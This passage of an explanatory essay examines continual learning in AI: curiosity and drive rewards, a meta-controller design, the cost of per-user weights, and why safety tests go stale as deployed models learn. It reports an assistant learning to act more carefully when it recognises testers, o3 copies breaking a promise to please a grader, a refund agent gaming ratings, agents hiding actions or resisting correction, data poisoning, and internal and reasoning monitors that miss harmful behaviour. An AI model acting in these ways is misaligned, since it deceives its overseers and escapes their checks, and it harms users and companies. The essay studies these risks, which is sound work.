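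Pathak and colleagues knew about the problem and partly solved it by training the summary φ to keep only what helps the network infer which action the agent took, so it would tend to omit leaves blowing in the wind. This works for a screen the agent can't affect, but not if the agent has a remote control, because the picture then depends on its actions. When Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television with a remote control in a simulated maze in 2018, it slowed the curious agent's learning drastically.

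Learning progress also has drawbacks. To measure it, an agent has to compare its errors on the same kind of thing at different times, and it may rarely encounter the same kind of thing twice in a large world. Some subjects also yield no progress at first. A child who hasn't learned any letters gets no better at predicting a page of text by staring at it, and an agent that followed the formula strictly would give up on reading. The formula also doesn't favour useful knowledge, so an agent could spend a month memorising a telephone directory.

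Most successes with these rewards have been in video games. Dupoux and colleagues note that applications to robots remain limited, which is a serious gap for a theory of motivation inspired by toddlers.

### Hunger as a reward

Animals also learn because they get hungry, cold and hurt. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned this into a formula in 2014. The agent has some internal quantities, each with an ideal level, and its drive D measures how far it is from those levels. Its reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive:

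r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a robot has one need, battery charge, with an ideal level of 10 units. Its reward is the reduction in D, the squared distance from that ideal. Charging from 4 units to 6 reduces D from 36 to 16, for a reward of 20. Charging from 8 to 10 reduces D from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. Continuing to 12 would raise D back to 4, for a reward of −4. The same two units therefore earn a larger reward when the battery is low, and the robot has no reason to collect charge without end, unlike an agent with an ordinary reward for charging.

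Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that robots should have soft, vulnerable bodies and a need to maintain them, so that what happens to a robot would matter for its survival. Such a need is closer to what people mean by a goal of one's own than a grader's score is. But engineers would still choose the bodily levels the robot tries to maintain, just as evolution set ours. The need would also give the robot a reason to learn only what helps it keep running, such as where the chargers are, and not a subject like chemistry.

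### A controller that decides when to learn

A system with several sources of motivation needs a part that decides which of them to act on. Dupoux and colleagues call this part System M, for meta-control. It would direct both learning by observation and learning by action, the two kinds they distinguish, without handling images or motor commands itself. They compare it to the part of a computer network that decides where data should go but doesn't carry the data.

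System M would read three kinds of signal. Some describe the state of the agent's own learning, such as uncertainty, prediction error, novelty and progress. Others are events that evolution has made important, including a direct gaze, a looming object or a drop. The rest come from the body, like pain or low energy. In response, System M would connect and disconnect the other parts, switch learning on and off, set internal rewards, and call up stored experiences for replay. An invented fragment for a household robot shows how this might work:

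| Signals | What the controller does |
| --- | --- |
| The robot can't predict the kettle, and a person is using it | Watches and improves its predictions |
| The robot can't predict the kettle, and nobody is there | Tries the switch and learns from the result |
| A trusted person looks at the robot and points to the switch | Attends to the switch and learns a lot from one example |
| The battery is low | Stops exploring and goes to the charger |
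| The robot is charging | Cuts off the cameras and motors and replays the day |

The last row copies sleep, in which the brain shuts out most sensation and movement while it replays memories.

Dupoux and colleagues think the rules in System M should stay fixed for the agent's whole life. They admit that this may seem extreme, since people pick up new ways of learning at school. But they argue that fixed rules can still produce complex kinds of learning, and that the signals can be crude. For example, a baby's preference for faces is really a preference for a dark T shape on a light background.

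Researchers have built parts of this proposed design, such as curiosity in game-playing programs and software that replays the most surprising experiences more often, but nobody has combined them into one controller. Dupoux and colleagues propose finding the rules through simulated evolution, in which a whole lifetime of learning counts as a single data point. This would require simulating millions of lifetimes, far more than current methods handle well.

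They also warn that internal rewards can stop serving their purpose. The agent in front of the noisy screen is a mild example. Evolution selected animals for reproducing, but play, exploration or food more often drives them from day to day, and these drives can lead to addiction or self-harm when the animals' surroundings change.

### Does merging learning and acting settle what is rewarded?

Merging does make exploration more worthwhile, even for an agent with an ordinary reward. Suppose that reading through the build folder would take the coding assistant an hour and save it ten minutes on every later task. An assistant that keeps nothing from one task to the next should never do it. One that remembers what it read comes out ahead after more than six tasks. If it discounts each later task by a factor γ, the total saving is

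10γ + 10γ² + 10γ³ + … = 10γ/(1 − γ)

minutes, which exceeds 60 only if γ is above 6/7, or about 0.86. At γ = 0.8 the saving is worth just 40 minutes, and the assistant should leave the folder alone.

This is the best argument for expecting a merged system to be more curious, and it fits *Reward Is Enough* well. But it needs two things that merging doesn't provide. First, the agent has to get credit for gains that come many tasks later. A company that scores each response separately would teach its agent to skip the reading. Second, the agent has to be free to spend an hour reading. Notes would also work, so the argument supports lasting memory in general, not constantly changing weights in particular.

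A reward also doesn't determine what an agent ends up pursuing. Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Learning after release could correct that error, because an agent that missed the coin would stop earning reward. It couldn't do the same for an agent whose goal is reward itself, because such an agent earns full reward whenever it correctly guesses what the grader will reward.

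A system could choose its own rewards, but what it learns may then vary from run to run. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. The model answered questions, mostly about itself and about moral dilemmas, gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and was trained on those rewards with reinforcement learning. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, and every run ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, one kind professed loyalty to the Party, another produced strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own work as "a full Band 10/10".

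The training method probably amplified small chance differences in scores. It compared 16 answers to each prompt, so if the model gave fifteen of them an 8 and one a 9, the 9 stood nearly four standard deviations above the average. Training would then push the model strongly towards whatever was unusual about that answer, and the changed model would score the next round.

Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project, and a larger model might have steadier preferences. Still, the learner acted, judged its own actions and changed as a result, and this loop didn't lead to any particular goal, let alone a love of learning. An engineer who wants a curious machine will have to put something like learning progress into its reward, or into whatever process produces the reward. Even in the design by Dupoux and colleagues, which leaves nearly everything else to the machine, people write the fitness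 function and build the worlds in which it evolves.

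## What stands in the way of letting deployed systems keep learning?

Even if merging learning and acting works, a developer may prefer to sell a model whose weights stay fixed. One set of weights is cheap to run for millions of people, and a safety test of those weights stays valid until the developer replaces them. Developers can avoid much of the extra running cost of continued learning by giving each user only a small set of extra weights. They don't yet have a good way to safety-test a system that keeps changing, even one that learns only by keeping notes.

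### One model for everybody

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Take a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes, and a chip that reads 3.2 terabytes a second. Reading the weights once takes 5 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 200 tokens a second. If 100 users share the model, the chip can produce a token for each of them every time it reads the weights, or 20,000 tokens a second at nearly the same cost. (Other limits, such as the memory each conversation needs, reduce this in practice.)

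If each of the 100 users has their own weights, the chip has to read 100 different sets, and the cost per token can rise a hundredfold. Storage also becomes a problem. A model as large as the biggest K2 needs about 750 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing a separate copy for each of a million customers would take about 750 petabytes.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. It keeps a shared table of weights W and gives each user a small correction:

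W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, the correction holds about 131,000, or 128 times fewer. The chip still reads W once for everybody. Transformer compares these corrections, called adapters, to sticky notes in a cookbook. Sticky notes work for small changes, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them.

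Training adds to the cost. The CLaaS system needed a second chip just to train its one learner. A company might pay for that if the assistant did much of an engineer's job, but a free chatbot couldn't cover the cost, so separate weights will probably appear first in expensive business products.

### Secrets, saboteurs and bad updates

A shared model that trains on its users' conversations may repeat one user's secrets to another. Separate weights for each user would prevent that, but an assistant also has to keep its own user's information from the wrong people. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with assistants that could read a fictional person's email, health records and finances. Their weights were fixed, but they could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. One wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have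 hidden them by default.

Users may also teach a model bad behaviour on purpose. Transformer warns that if a model updated every time it got feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 100 hostile examples can undo extensive safety training. Pooling many users' data would dilute such an attack. Cursor's Tab, for example, learns from at least 25 million requests at a time, so 100 examples would be at most one request in 250,000. But an attack that succeeded anyway would reach every user. An attack on a personal model isn't diluted, but it affects only one user. That user needn't be the attacker, because an assistant may also learn from emails and web pages that strangers wrote.

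Bad updates are hard to undo. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a harmful stored document can be deleted, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights. A developer can restore an older copy of the model, but this also erases everything useful the model has learned since. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, a fault noticed after 30 days is 144 versions old.

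Another option is to delete the bad examples and retrain from the older copy. Physical Intelligence, which already restarts each round of training from the original weights, could do this fairly easily. A company that trains on conversations would have to keep those conversations, and customers concerned about privacy may ask it not to.

### How a safety test goes out of date

Outside testing of AI models works roughly like this:

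1. A developer gives a model, M, to a testing institute.
2. The institute tests M for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and writes a report.
3. The developer releases M, and the report applies to what people are using.

If the model learns from its users, it soon becomes M′, then M″, and the report describes a model that nobody uses any more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its tests and then learns for six months. Its behaviour can change in several ways without an attacker. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to its refusals usually have good reasons, so it learns to give in. It may even learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more carefully when it sees them.

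The obvious response is to keep testing, as Cursor does before each release. How much testing that takes depends on how small a change the developer wants to catch. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and after some updates it complies with 2%. If each version gets n test prompts, the difference stands out from chance by two standard errors when

2√((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)/n) = 0.01

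which gives n = 1,180. A company could easily run that many prompts on one shared model every five hours. Testing a million personal models once a day would take about 1.2 billion prompts a day, so separate weights make testing more expensive as well as serving.

Slow changes are easy to miss. If each update raises the rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, a test of this size won't detect the difference between consecutive versions, but the rate will have doubled after 100 updates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents that learn over hundreds or thousands of interactions. It describes simulations in which behaviour changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though it treats that number as a rough guide. A developer should therefore compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version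 that passed the original tests.

One remedy the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes is a drift bound, which would require new tests once a model differed by a certain amount from the version that passed. But it is hard to choose what to measure. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a model could switch from refusing all dangerous requests to accepting them all while its behaviour changed on only 0.01% of requests.

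Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable, because a model that trains on them may learn to pass them without becoming safer. A developer can leave its own tests out of the training data but may not know which conversations come from an outside tester.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, assume a clear line between developing a system and deploying it. That is mostly right, though the Act does anticipate systems that keep learning. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date. A high-risk system that changes substantially has to go through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption suits something like a fault detector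 whose error rate should stay within a known range. A provider would find it much harder to document in advance what a general assistant will learn from millions of people.

### Harmless lessons that make models less safe

Experiments suggest that this kind of drift is a problem even when the training data are harmless. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, to write code, summarise German texts and answer science questions in sequence. In all six possible task orders, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than they had at the start. The training used LoRA adapters, so the method that makes separate weights practical doesn't protect a model's safety behaviour.

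They also tried mixing 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 training examples. Training Mistral to copy the model answers in these examples lowered its rate of harmful compliance to 51 points below where it had started, on average, but raised its refusal rate for harmless requests that looked dangerous by 53 points. A gentler method, which trained the model to keep its original token scores on the same examples, lowered harmful compliance by about 5 points and raised needless refusals by about 5.

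The gentler method is promising for a system that keeps learning, because it keeps the model close to the version that testers examined. But it also preserves that version's faults. Mistral's rate of complying with harmful requests fell by 51 points, so it must have complied with more than half of them before any of this training.

Self-training can have a similar effect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. All of them became less safe, and the two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps did so gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

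Fixed weights don't prevent drift either. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent with 480 billion weights summarise useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. With those notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, largely ruled out the explanation that longer prompts alone had distracted the agent. They gave agents memories of harmless web tasks, then replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that three of the models carried out.

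| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The memories seem to do harm because they are all about completing tasks, which makes an agent more likely to complete the next one even when it should refuse. Safety got worse as agents retrieved more memories, and none of the seven models tested returned to its original level of safety. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

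Drift can also be sudden. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved well for dozens of rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds earn high ratings. Its safety collapsed around round 60. A company that tested its agent monthly could easily pay out a lot of money before it noticed a change like that.

The size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain. Das and colleagues searched for cases in which agents that had revised their own instructions, memory or tools failed a safety test and ordinary agents did not. In the resulting tests, the revised agents failed 43.9% of the time and the ordinary ones never failed. Across all the test prompts generated during the search, the revised agents failed 32% of the time and the ordinary ones 24%. That is a better comparison, although the researchers were still looking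 for prompts that cause trouble. The revised agents also completed more tasks in the final tests, 47% against 36%, so a company would have a reason to use them anyway.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats memory as separate from continual learning because people can delete a document. Being able to delete it helps when something goes wrong. But these results show that a growing set of notes can also make a safety test outdated, so companies that sell agents with memory already have a version of the testing problem.

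### Watching the model from inside

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could eventually help researchers check models that keep learning. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, for example, they could check those after every batch of updates, which would be much quicker than trying thousands of prompts. These checks might also reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed.

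Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a simple version of this idea. They tracked a direction in each network's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and that earlier research had linked to refusal. On Mistral, copying the safety examples changed this direction more than the gentler method did, yet the model complied with far fewer harmful requests. A monitor that tracked only this direction would therefore have flagged the safer model. On Llama, most refusals remained even after the researchers removed the direction. Other tools may do better, but they would need to find every way a model can produce a refusal, including ones that appear during later training.

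Reading an agent's written reasoning is more practical for now. A monitor built by Das and colleagues caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of cases where the fault was in a tool the agent had written earlier. When an agent uses a tool that leaks private data by default, its reasoning can look harmless.

### Could learning from experience make AI safer?

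Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that acts on its own for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. But they also expect three safety benefits.

They argue that a learning agent can adapt when the world changes, for example by working around broken hardware. It could also notice when its behaviour causes concern or distress, and change it. This would help if the person harmed were present and reacted quickly. In the refund case, however, the customers were delighted, and the company that lost money wasn't part of the conversation. CodeBot's users were annoyed by its refusals, so adapting to their dissatisfaction made it less safe. An agent can also avoid signs of concern by hiding what it does. Later copies of o3 broke a promise in order to please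 their grader, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

They also argue that people can correct a bad reward gradually. In their example, if an agent pursued paperclip production too far, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. Cursor's fix for Composer's needless questions gives this some support, but that mistake did little harm and was easy to see. An agent that plans months ahead might foresee that a correction would stop it from getting what it currently pursues, which would give it a reason to appear not to need one. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

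Finally, they point out that physical experiments take time. Even a drug designed with AI needs trials that can't be finished overnight, which may limit how fast AI improves itself. This is a sensible point about medicine, but it applies much less to programming or mathematics, where the experiments run on computers. Even in robotics, a large fleet can accumulate years of practice in days. Slow experiments also wouldn't delay the spread of a bad update, which could reach a fleet like AgiBot's in under a minute.

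### Why companies may merge them anyway

Patel has made the strongest commercial argument for merging. Unlike people, copies of a model could pool what they learn in different jobs, so one model would in effect learn every job at once. If 1,000 copies each worked for a day, the shared model would gain 1,000 days of experience, or more than four working years. He thinks this could produce something like an intelligence explosion even if the learning algorithm didn't improve any further.

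The arithmetic holds only if lessons from one job help with others, or at least don't overwrite what the system learned from them. Skills learned by AgiBot's fleet transferred to robots that had supplied no data, but all the robots were doing the same jobs. Spark's lessons from one banking task helped little with the next, even within a single job. Pooling lessons also makes the privacy problem worse, because the most valuable lessons from a law firm or a bank may be the ones its competitors most want.

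Narrower systems already show that continued learning can save money. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without forgetting older ones still in production, and storing all the old sensor data was impractical. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and online learning. A factory can accept this kind of updating with fewer worries than a chatbot developer, because a maintenance model has no trained refusals that an update could erase.

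There is also an argument that the techniques language models need may already exist. These models store more facts in their weights than any person could learn, and they can quickly pick up a new notation from their context. They mainly lack a way to move what they learn from context into weights. The layers that Behrouz and colleagues added to Llama models do some of this transfer. Transformer also describes Titans, an earlier Google design in which a small memory module updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. If designs like these work at full scale, the main obstacles will be the cost and safety problems rather than the learning itself.

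*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model adjusts its own weights. The model was given a deliberately broken version of itself and had to find and repair the fault. Larger models did this better. Downes thinks people may come to see the November paper as a turning point. But repairing a planted fault is easier to check than learning from a month at work, where there is no correct version to compare with.

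Bing Liu, the textbook author, is less impressed by the Google designs. He told Transformer that the one by Behrouz and colleagues probably just makes models "forget a little bit less". He also warned that systems with several parts learning at once can become very hard to control, because when something goes wrong it isn't clear which part caused it.
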